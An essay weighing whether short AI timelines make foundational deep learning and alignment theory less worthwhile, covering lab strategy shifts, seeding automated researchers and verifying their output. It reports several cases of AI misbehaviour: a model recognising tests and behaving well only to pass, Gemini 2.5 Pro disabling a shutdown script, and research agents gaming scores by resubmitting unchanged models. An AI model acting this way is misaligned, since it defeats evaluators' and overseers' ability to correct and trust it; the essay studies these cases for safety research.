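Foundational science may keep some of its value on short timelines, but the people doing it might achieve more elsewhere. The case for setting slow research aside is that it will not finish in the little time that remains, while applied safety and policy work can help now, and the same people could do that work instead.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) claims that unfinished theory could still guide automated researchers. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied that if powerful AI is months or a few years away, working on theory with no immediate use takes time away from work on current models or governance. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that short timelines reduced the usefulness of long-horizon research by "probably a factor of 10". He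 was thinking mainly of agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, which is further from present AI systems than a theory of training is.

In the earlier worked example, the science was worth about a third as much to the planner with short timelines as to the planner with long ones (14.1% against 40.1%). The short-timeline planner would have to raise the probability of a 2027 deadline from 60% to about 91% to get a tenfold difference, keeping 2035 three times as likely as 2045. On those numbers, Segerie's figure suits someone who is nearly sure the deadline is close, but not someone who only thinks it likely.

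Whether a theorist should switch also depends on how good they would be at the other work. Switching does more good if

*q* > (value of an hour of theory) ÷ (value of an hour of applied work by a specialist)

where *q* is how productive the theorist would be at applied work compared with a specialist. Suppose that on long timelines an hour of theory is worth three times as much as an hour of applied work, and that short timelines reduce only the value of theory. (The 3 is invented.) After a tenfold cut the ratio is 0.3, so even a theorist who would be a third as productive as a specialist should switch. After a threefold cut the ratio is about 1, and only a theorist who would match the specialist should.

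### Organisations that changed course

In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put policy and communications ahead of research. It had become more doubtful that technical work would produce results in time unless policy gave it longer. Politicians and the public had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously in 2023 than MIRI expected. By December 2024, MIRI was saying that alignment research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, though it still supported some of this research.

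MIRI's timelines were not especially short by current standards. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of its researchers gave AGI forecasts, and the median was nine years. They stopped expecting research to finish in time largely because they thought alignment was very hard. Someone who thinks it is easier could accept the same forecast and continue the research.

Google DeepMind's safety plan depends more directly on when powerful AI might arrive. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. They are very uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, which developers could put into practice quickly whenever they needed it, and concentrate on measures that fit existing ways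 of building models.

### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, is the clearest case of researchers leaving slow work for faster work. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had stopped expecting that to succeed. Later that year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the team had turned to problems whose solutions would directly help AGI go well.

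Much of their disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, the tool that Anthropic and others had used to find cleaner concepts inside models. The team spent most of 2024 on them. At first it tried to make the autoencoders reproduce a model's internal activity more accurately, but better reproduction didn't show whether the tool was useful. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

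Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether the tool could help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. It did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a separate conference paper, reports that simple methods matched sparse autoencoders on several other tasks, such as spotting misleading correlations in data. Nanda and colleagues still think sparse autoencoders are good at finding things that nobody was looking for, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field had put into them.

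Their favourite example of the new approach is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's usual alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers recorded the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activity while it ran. With its awareness of being tested partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

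This helped with a real audit before release, and it didn't require a theory of how the model worked. But Nanda and colleagues point out that the subtraction could in principle have added misbehaviour, if the difference between the recordings also contained concepts related to misalignment. They doubt this happened, but think researchers need to check for it. That check is harder without a better understanding of what such directions represent.

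Under the new approach, researchers choose a goal that matters for future systems and a "proxy task" that they can measure on today's models to track progress towards it. They can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether the results help with any such task. The team also tries simple methods first. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

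Timelines are only part of the reason for the change. Nanda and colleagues particularly value work that pays off within two to five years, but they say shorter feedback loops would be better even if AGI were 20 years away. They compare basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark". Their argument applies even for people who expect long timelines, provided that slow research lacks milestones. Much of learning mechanics has them, since theorists can predict a learning rate or a loss curve and check it within days. However, these milestones measure progress in understanding training, which may or may not help safety.

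They also think some fraction of the field should pursue basic science, and they would welcome a complicated method from singular learning theory if it verifiably worked. But they claim that too many researchers already favour curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical. They admitted that they found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular was overcrowded.

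### Reactions to the turn

Within days, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding matters most when more than one explanation fits a model's outward behaviour, as when the model might be scheming. People who know why a safety method works are also more likely to notice when it's about to fail on a new kind of model.

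Gao thinks progress has been considerable. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. His own group has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is uneven because his group trained models to be easier to interpret, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing model. Gao hopes the work could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. He also says that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. That is a good reason to keep working on the problem, but it doesn't suggest the work will finish by 2027.

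One critic of the DeepMind announcement objected to its whole approach to choosing research, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from incremental work, which can reduce the risk from AI substantially even if it never "solves" alignment. Both could be right about history, but a planner with a five-year deadline needs to know how often open-ended research produces something useful within five years. Two famous successes can't show that, and Darwin worked on his theory for about twenty years before publishing it.

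*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a problem with judging all research by performance on tasks. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than studying its behaviour, so if both are judged by the same measure, the interpretability work that survives may be whatever outperformed behavioural methods, whether or not it explained anything. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position. It agrees that research needs grounding in real behaviour but argues that both camps are missing something. It is too early to say which approach will help safety more.

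### How certain the deadline has to be

David Manheim, who has long defended foundational research for AI safety, thinks its critics treat their most likely timeline as certain. In his comment on Nesov's post, he said that people who don't consider several possible futures will undervalue research that would matter a great deal in some of them. The worked example supports him, since nearly all of the science's value to the short-timeline planner came from deadlines the planner thought less likely.

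Manheim adds that an early form of AGI could arrive soon and superintelligence much later, and that aligning early AGI wouldn't necessarily make superintelligence safe. Shah and colleagues seem to leave room for this, because their plan leaves new risks from superintelligence to future work. Suppose the short-timeline planner had based the 2027 deadline on when AGI would arrive, but now thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the decisive systems will be superintelligences whose developers could use new science until 2035. This moves 20 percentage points of probability from 2027 to 2035 and raises the overall chance that the science is ready in time from 14.1% to 18.9%.

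However, the gap between AGI and superintelligence may be short if AGI automates AI research and progress then accelerates as sharply as Chan and colleagues' estimates suggest. Manheim's longer gap therefore requires something to slow AI progress, such as regulation, a shortage of computing power or experiments that can't be sped up.

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), independent alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the bolder claim that the length of the timeline rarely matters. He estimates that developers would need around 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best alignment idea available at any given moment. He argues that people should work on the best idea they have if AI will take off sooner than that, and otherwise look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, whether they have 10 years or 100. For recruitment and training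 he puts the threshold at about five years, because a promising beginner may need three to five years of study. He thinks even policies such as buying up chip companies depend on timelines only within about five years.

Wentworth's argument is a good reply to anyone who would abandon research because AGI might come in eight years. But it doesn't help researchers choose between projects. A project that needs three years and one that needs fifteen both count as looking for better ideas, but only the first can be finished in eight years. As a reader pointed out to Wentworth, many alignment ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines. His argument also doesn't particularly favour theory, since he allows that experiments and engineering might be the best way to improve understanding.

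The threshold has also become more important since Wentworth wrote. In 2022, most forecasters were very confident that AI would not take off within 18 months. In late 2026, Lifland expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. By Wentworth's rule, people who share that forecast and expect automated research to lead quickly to the decisive systems should now implement the best ideas they have.

Even if the deadline is further off, slow research may not finish in time. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update thought that researchers could solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. By the commenter's count, only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and many of them had similar backgrounds, so their failure was weak evidence that others would fail. Breakthroughs can also look sudden to outsiders, as special relativity did. This is a reason not to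 extrapolate from the slow progress so far, but it doesn't help predict when a breakthrough will come.

### If no applied work would help

The opportunity cost of slow research depends on near-term work being worth something. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues that researchers should work on long-term projects if they believe that AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe soon and that no available approach can make this less likely in the near term. They will probably never finish these projects, but near-term work is worth nothing by assumption, so even a 1% chance of having enough time is better.

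The logic is sound, but few people should accept the premise that every near-term approach will fail, and the post's author doesn't. The post's discussion includes the objection that people have barely tried these approaches, so nobody can be confident that all of them will fail. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is some evidence that they can do at least a little good. The premise has to cover policy as well as technical work. MIRI was about as pessimistic about near-term alignment as anyone, and it turned to policy because it thought an international halt, though very unlikely to succeed, had a better chance than any other plan.

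A weaker version of the argument is more useful. If applied methods help with current models but will probably fail on much more capable ones, applied work is worth less than its immediate results suggest, and researchers give up less by choosing theory instead. Gao says researchers already know that many pragmatic methods will eventually break and only hope they will last long enough. Shah and colleagues answer that capabilities should rise without large sudden jumps, so developers can test their methods as models improve and fix what breaks. How much to discount applied work therefore depends partly on how smoothly AI progresses.

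### Whether theorists can switch

DeepMind's interpretability researchers could change direction fairly easily. They already knew how to work with a large model's internals and test explanations of its behaviour, and Nanda and colleagues report that these skills transfer well to other safety problems. Many specialists in infinitely wide networks or the geometry of singularities have less of this experience. Their *q* might be low for a year or more while they learned these skills, and a deadline at the end of 2027 would leave them little time to use them.

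MIRI faced the same problem when it moved towards policy. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in the strategy update. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted MIRI to aim more of it at safety standards and regulation. A reader of MIRI's announcement welcomed the new strategy but wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge could do public outreach.

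Looking for a better project takes time too. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who abandon projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months searching for something faster. If a researcher has 14 months left and takes four to find a new project, the new work must be 1.4 times as valuable per month to match what the old project would have produced.

Researchers aren't neutral judges of their own abilities, though. Segerie suspects that some theorists defend long-horizon work because they have invested in it, and Nanda and colleagues admit to a weakness for intellectually satisfying methods. A theorist who feels unsuited to applied work could test this by spending a month on an applied project with someone experienced.

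The value of adding one more person also depends on how many are already doing the work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. That is few for work that could help with every new model, so capable newcomers would probably still find important problems that nobody else was working on. In a crowded area they would add less, so a specialist's average output would overstate what a theorist gives up by not moving there.

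The case for setting slow research aside holds for someone who is highly confident of a near deadline, can switch quickly to applied work, and would join work that is effective and needs more people. An experienced interpretability researcher at an AI company who is 90% sure of a deadline before 2029 may well meet these conditions, but they probably don't hold for a mathematician who gives the same deadline a 50% chance and would need a year of retraining.

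## The argument that today's work pays off by guiding automated researchers

The worked example gives the science a 1% chance of maturing by the end of 2027 and leaves out seeding. If people could hand unfinished theory to automated researchers, the science might still help on that timeline. Nesov argued in April 2025 that they could. His argument has three premises:

1. Automated researchers, or AI systems that greatly speed up human researchers, arrive some time before the deadline.
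2. What those systems work on, and how well they do it, depends on which lines of research people already understand.
3. Partial work now improves that understanding.

If all three hold, research can be worth doing even when people would need decades to make it useful without AI help. Nesov adds that this is true even if long timelines are unlikely.

The gap between the arrival of automated researchers and the deadline can be short. If they advance a field 50 times as fast as people do now, they would make 25 years of progress at today's pace in six months. But the argument fails for someone who expects them to start designing their own successors immediately, without human direction, because then there would be no gap.

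Nesov thinks even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can be used to instruct automated researchers. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement, which would be bad if they weren't yet sure it was trustworthy. He also thinks that if human researchers have already cleared up some of the confusion, even in the last months before AI takes off, people will choose better research directions and the systems will make more progress on them.

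Nesov concludes only that it is reasonable to keep prioritising such research. A commenter, Kabir Kumar, suggested retitling the post to make the stronger claim that, under short timelines, the value of long-horizon research is that it can prompt future AIs.

### From agent foundations to deep learning science

Nesov was thinking mainly of agent foundations. He contrasted it with language model interpretability and AI control (ways of using AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted), which could plausibly help soon without any handover. Deep learning science falls somewhere in between, because engineers already use parts of it, such as μP, but a full theory may be decades away.

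Results in learning mechanics are often easier for people to judge than results in agent foundations. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people have a good record of evaluating empirical alignment research, which looks like normal science, but that in conceptual research, thinking about an answer is a fairly weak way to check it. Agent foundations is mostly conceptual, while much of learning mechanics is empirical. If an automated researcher claims to have a better rule for the learning rate, a person can train a few models to test it.

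Deep learning science is easier to hand over to automated researchers if they can easily test its ideas, but the earlier human work then matters less, because they can find out for themselves which ideas are good. AI companies will also want the parts of the field that make training cheaper, whether or not anyone in AI safety has worked on them first. Automated researchers could more easily miss an idea in agent foundations that nobody has written down.

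So seeding is probably most useful for the conceptual parts of deep learning science, such as deciding when two networks have learned similar representations. In Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, an interview from April 2026, Jamie Simon expects that the networks' representations will be similar under some definitions and not under others, and thinks the choice of definition matters more than the answer. He suspects that a useful definition must reflect which functions a simple model could easily learn from the representation. Although this doesn't settle the question, the next researcher could use it to narrow the search for a definition.

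### Saved labour and better direction

An unfinished theory could help automated researchers by saving them work or by pointing them in a better direction. The first benefit may be tiny. If they advance the field 50 times as fast as people do now, then

time saved = time people have already spent ÷ 50

A year of work by the whole field therefore saves automated researchers about a week. If the field has a hundred people who contribute equally, one person's year saves less than two hours.

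A week could still matter if events move quickly. Suppose the theory would mature within a year of automated researchers arriving, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in that year. By the marginal formula, finishing a week earlier raises the chance of meeting the deadline by about 2 percentage points. The single researcher's two hours raise it by about 0.02 percentage points.

Ord had already said that one reason to delay specific research is that future tools will make it easier. Automated researchers are an extreme case of such tools, so his advice to put early effort into setting direction applies more strongly if they are coming soon.

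People save more time by doing work that automated researchers can't speed up much. If AI does conceptual work only three times as fast as people, a year of human work now saves four months later. If an experiment takes a year no matter who runs it, starting now saves up to a year. A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of research on ageing, which needs long records of slow processes that AI could later analyse. Deep learning has few experiments that slow. The nearest equivalent may be saving snapshots of large training runs, because nobody can recover the middle of a run without paying to repeat it.

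Better guidance can be worth much more than saved labour. Suppose automated researchers have time to pursue two of ten directions that look equally promising, and only one of the ten will produce a useful theory. If they choose at random, they have a 20% chance of success. If earlier human work has ruled out five of the wrong directions, the chance is 40%. The advantage shrinks as the time available grows, and disappears if they can pursue all ten.

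People will also have to keep giving direction after the handover. Automated researchers could produce far more results than anyone can read, and somebody will have to decide which ones to believe and follow up. A person who has spent years studying what counts as a feature should notice a bad definition sooner than someone new to the problem. Part of the value of today's work is therefore the expertise it gives the people who do it, which would be lost if they left the field.

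### Whether seeding supplies most of the value

In the worked example, the planner with short timelines puts a 60% chance on a 2027 deadline, and the total chance of success without seeding is 14.1%. If seeding adds a chance *s* of success in the 2027 case, it adds 0.6 × *s* to the total. For today's work to matter *mainly* as a starting point for automated researchers, this must exceed 14.1 percentage points, so *s* must exceed 23.5%.

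| Chance that seeding adds in 2027 (*s*) | Addition to the total | New total | Share due to seeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 17.1% | 18% |
| 10% | 6 | 20.1% | 30% |
| 23.5% | 14.1 | 28.2% | 50% |
| 40% | 24 | 38.1% | 63% |

A chance of 23.5% is high for an outcome that depends on three conditions. Automated researchers must arrive with enough time left, someone must set them to work on the theory, and the earlier human work must make the difference between success and failure. If each condition has the same probability, given the ones before it, that probability must be about 62%. The last condition is especially demanding because it excludes every case in which automated researchers would have succeeded anyway. If each probability is 50%, *s* is 12.5% and seeding accounts for about a third of the value.

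The result depends heavily on how sure the planner is of a 2027 deadline. With the weights of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 used earlier for someone nearly certain of it, the total without seeding is only about 2.5%, and seeding supplies most of the value once *s* passes 3%. For the planner with long timelines, who gives 2027 a 10% chance, seeding can't supply most of the value, because even certain success in 2027 would add less than 10 points to a total of 40.1%.

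Seeding might also help on the later timelines, if automated researchers take over the science before 2035 or 2045. If it adds the same *s* in all three cases, the threshold for the short-timeline planner falls to 14.1%. But the estimated 25% and 60% chances that the science matures by those dates may already include help from automated researchers, in which case adding *s* would count some of that help twice.

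### Wrong theories and convenient arguments

In a comment on Nesov's post, Segerie asks how sure anyone can be that current research is heading in the right direction. If it isn't, passing it on to future AIs could entrench bad ideas. He suggests giving them less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification.

The history of deep learning theory gives some support to this worry. If people had directed automated researchers in 2012 using the best theory of the time, the researchers might have spent their effort on guarantees that turned out not to explain why large networks work so well. Small experiments would probably have revealed the problem before long, but a similar mistake in agent foundations could last much longer.

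Suppose that in the example with ten directions, people rule out five they believe are wrong, and the right direction is still on their list with probability *p*. Automated researchers who follow the list succeed with probability 0.4 × *p*. This beats choosing at random if *p* is above 50%. But if the automated researchers' own judgement would give them a 30% chance, following the list helps only if *p* is above 75%. If their own judgement would give them 40% or more, the list can't help. So as AI gets better at choosing research, human direction adds less and a wrong theory does more harm. Automated researchers could treat the human theory as evidence instead of an instruction, but then people are again relying on the AI's judgement.

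Another commenter pointed out that the argument assumes approaches that suit human researchers also suit AI. Some approaches that people would never think of might work well for AI. Some topics are hard to hand over to AI because the results are hard to judge, and people should probably trust an AI researcher's good faith less than a colleague's. Manheim replied that such topics are still worth investigating with AI, although the standard is higher.

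The argument is also too general to help a funder choose between projects. Nesov says that *any* research changes the mix of directions that people could hand over to automated researchers, but this is as true of bad projects as of good ones. A reader asked whether the argument covers ideas so ambitious that a superintelligence would have to do nearly all the work. It does seem to, so a funder needs some other reason to think a particular project will give useful direction.

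Theorists have an interest in believing the argument, and one commenter called it a way to make people feel better. It could still be correct. But the best preparation for automated researchers is very unlikely to be exactly the work that theorists were doing before they thought about them, so a theorist who accepts the argument should expect to change some of their plans.

### "AI will understand itself before we do"

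Simon and colleagues give three replies to the broader objection that people have no reason to build a theory of deep learning if AI will build one first.

They first reply that theory is already useful and will become more so as it develops. This is a fair defence of the science in general, but it has little bearing on safety.

They also think it unlikely that AI working alone will suddenly solve deep learning theory. They expect breakthroughs during a transitional period to come from human scientists working with AI. Nesov's argument depends on such a period. However, they offer this as a judgement and give no evidence about how long the period would last. Lifland's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 suggests it could be short.

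The most important reply for safety is that some people will have to oversee AI systems unless people trust those systems to police themselves, and a theory that humans can understand gives the overseers "a foot in the door". This is true even if AI finishes the theory. For example, a company that receives an AI-written proof that its next model is safe would want someone other than the AI to check the proof's assumptions.

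People may not have to develop the theory themselves. Students learn in a term what took physicists decades to discover, and people could presumably learn a theory of deep learning from the AI that found it. But if nobody understood the subject beforehand, they would have to rely on the AI's explanation alone. The most useful preparation for oversight is therefore a group of people who know the subject well enough to disagree with the AI, together with tests that don't depend on what it tells them.

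### What theorists would do differently

In the highest-rated comment on Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic observed that preparing research for AI agents to finish calls for different priorities than preparing it for people. For deep learning science, the most important change is probably to spend more time stating problems precisely.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) sorts alignment research by how soon AI will be able to do it. In March 2026, he expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. He was far less optimistic about formalisation, which means turning a vague concern into an answerable question. An AI can propose 20 ways to define "deceptive alignment", but he thinks a person still has to judge which one captures the actual worry. He expected AI to roughly double the speed of this work and did not expect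 a larger change within 18 months. Three of the five research agendas he was considering still lacked the right precise questions.

Africa admitted that he had little quantitative evidence about formalisation, so the 18 months are a guess. He had better evidence that AI could soon do theoretical work that somebody had already specified, though he thought this might lag behind machine-learning experiments by 6 to 12 months. He noted that the best model scored 37.5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version by September. The benchmark supplies the problems, so this result doesn't show that AI can choose good ones. But it strengthens the case for people to work on stating theorems and leave the proofs until later.

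Some of the open problems that Simon and colleagues list are nearly ready to hand over to automated researchers. If a theory predicts the slope of a scaling law, for example, an experiment can test that prediction. No comparable test exists for a definition of a feature. A theorist could spend the next year working out what any acceptable definition would have to predict, so that automated researchers would have a criterion to work toward.

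People can also build ways to check answers. In the Imbue interview, Daniel Kunin describes studying networks on tasks where he already knows which features they should learn. One is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where networks learn features that resemble waves. He and Simon have proved why these features appear, using a framework for networks that start training with very small weights. He is also considering next-word prediction on artificial sequences generated by a random process with known probabilities, where he would know what a perfect predictor would do.

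Tasks like these could help people check the work of automated researchers. If an AI proposes a general theory of how networks acquire features, people can first test it on tasks where they already know the answer. They could reject a theory that fails before spending time testing it on a large language model, though a theory that passes might still not hold for one.

Checks of this kind are especially valuable for safety. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* noted that people can ultimately measure capabilities research by things like revenue, but can evaluate alignment only with their own, possibly faulty, judgement. A commenter on Nesov's post likewise thought that, if AI assistance is near, the most important things are a framework for verifying an approach and information about whether it can ultimately work.

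The same commenter thought the argument favours approaches where people can do the hard part first. For example, suppose a project needs a year of conceptual work and a year of engineering, and people have one year before they hand it over. Suppose also that automated researchers do the engineering 100 times as fast as people and the conceptual work three times as fast (these speeds are invented). The automated researchers would need another four months to finish if people spent their year on the engineering, but only about four days if people spent it on the conceptual work. Doing the conceptual work first also lets people find out before the handover if the conceptual problem has no solution.

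Jurkovic recommends leaving engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort compared with other work, which may be soon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from 2026, predicts that by the end of the year AI will succeed half the time on some software projects that would take a person years or even decades. The prediction covers only projects that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. A large toolkit for measuring networks could well fit that description, so a small group that spent 2027 writing one by hand might be wasting its time.

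There are reasons for theorists not to put off all practical work. Jurkovic notes that substantial engineering results can make a research direction more credible, which may affect whether anyone later assigns automated researchers to it. Theorists also need experiments now to find out which of their concepts are wrong. And if useful automation arrives later than expected, a theorist who has put off everything practical will have lost time on the 2035 and 2045 timelines, where most of the science's value lies even for a planner who expects short timelines. Work on precise problems and good tests is useful on all of these timelines, so it is safer than a plan that works only if automated researchers arrive on schedule.

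Theorists could also practise directing AI. Jurkovic expects there may be a period when agents carry out research very well but manage it poorly, and companies want human experts to supervise large numbers of them. Wentworth disagreed with him about how much company leaders will matter, but also thought that researchers should learn to use AI researchers productively. People can start learning this now. In April 2026, Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, was already running about 100 agents in parallel, though to write software rather than develop theory.

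## Whether automated researchers could and would take the work up

Seeding can help on an early timeline only if automated researchers can continue the theory and people can check their results. Somebody must also give the researchers the task and the computing power, and they must finish before the deadline.

### What AI agents could do in 2026

AI agents did best on research where they had a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one AI chip, and received a score. For each safety benchmark,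 the score was

share of the gap closed = (new result − original result) ÷ (perfect result − original result)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The evaluation also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

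Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. The researchers submitted 30 ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it.

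They also found little benefit from seeding agents with human ideas. The 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 in which agents chose their own direction, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. However, every agent had already read a survey of the published literature. When Chen and colleagues removed that survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried each condition only once. The agents also stuck closely to the dominant published approach, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique.

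A field's published work may therefore guide agents more than a suggestion from a single expert does. This gives theorists a reason to write up partial results clearly, but a wrong theory could also spread this way, as Segerie feared.

Agents did much worse when they had no score to optimize. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data has changed since a model was trained. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented chips to answer each question. The papers' original authors then graded the results, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

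The agents did all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken machines. They started with hypotheses similar to the original authors' but abandoned them on weak evidence. The agent studying personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent studying tabular data rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist, which one of the original authors called a "proof by example" fallacy. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures.

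This is discouraging for foundational theory, because a theorist needs to recognise a dead end and to know that a few failed attempts don't prove that something is impossible. But the sample is tiny, and both questions were empirical. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

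OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents still depend on people for direction. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics. Over half of the agents' successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range needed at least one human intervention, though an intervention could range from a small correction to a new plan. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Such an agent could run a theorist's experiments, but searching for a definition of a feature is not yet a well-defined task.

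Direct evidence about AI-produced deep learning theory is scarce. *VALG* (2026) presents an agentic system for machine learning theory research, so people are at least building tools for it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues in *Automating AI Research* that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering but can't yet invent radical new ideas. He thinks it is unclear how much of AI research it can automate.

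### Which results people could check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes normal science and conceptual research from "number go up" research, in which a metric such as test loss settles whether the work succeeded. In normal science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what it means. People can judge conceptual research only by thinking and arguing, and he worries most about automating it because they disagree about it so persistently.

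A deep new idea doesn't count as conceptual in this sense if people can test it by the time they need to judge it. Carlsmith counts Einstein's relativity as testable. Much of deep learning science is testable too, though the parts closest to safety are often the hardest to check.

| An automated researcher's claim | How people could check it |
|---|---|
| A better learning-rate rule | Train some models and compare the loss |
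| A predicted slope for a scaling law | Write down the prediction, then train larger models |
| A theorem about infinitely wide networks | Check the proof, then see whether networks of normal width behave the same way |
| Singular learning theory applies to ordinary training | Experiment on small networks, then on larger ones |
| A definition of a feature | Mostly by argument, until the definition predicts something |
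| A trained model has no deceptive mechanism | Examine its internals and test its behaviour, then argue about whether the checks could have missed anything |

In October 2026, OpenAI gave formal checking a large test by publishing 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned the results without such proofs could contain errors.

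If a specialist needed two days to judge each manuscript, judging all 722 would take about six working years, so computer-checked proofs could save a lot of labour. But Lean only confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. People still have to decide whether the definitions capture what they meant and whether the theorem matters. Clark describes an earlier project in which mathematicians directed a Gemini model at about 700 open problems. The model produced 13 solutions, and the mathematicians considered one of them interesting.

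Deep learning theory has the additional problem that a correct theorem may not describe real networks. An automated researcher could prove that a certain kind of shortcut never forms in an infinitely wide network, and Lean could verify every line of the proof. Only experiments could show whether the result held in a network that a company might use. Theorists who hand work to an automated researcher should therefore ask for a prediction about a real network as well as a proof.

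The amount of output from automated researchers will make checking harder. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words in that time. The gap is around 10,000-fold, but it probably overstates the difficulty for theory, since months of work might lead to one theorem and a few predictions, and nobody needs to read all of the working.

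People can also make it harder for agents to cheat. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method before it saw any results, so it couldn't invent an explanation afterwards. They still caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. Experiments and proofs are especially valuable when people don't fully trust the researcher, because they can repeat the experiment or check the proof themselves.

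Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first, then using it to improve how people check everything else, including conceptual work. For example, automated researchers could plant errors in theoretical papers and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. The same approach could help people check definitions of a feature, though success on planted errors wouldn't guarantee that they could spot a subtly wrong concept.

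### Who would assign the work

Commenters on Nesov's post disagreed about who would decide what automated researchers work on. Jurkovic thought agents would pursue a direction only if company leaders chose it, or deferred to AI agents that chose it. He therefore thought theorists need credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help, and that without these their preparation would probably be wasted. But he allowed that agents might recognise the value of an unpopular direction and persuade the leaders.

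Wentworth replied that company leaders would hardly matter, because no company had a large lead or kept its best models private for long. Outside researchers could therefore use models close to the best for whatever they liked, as they already did.

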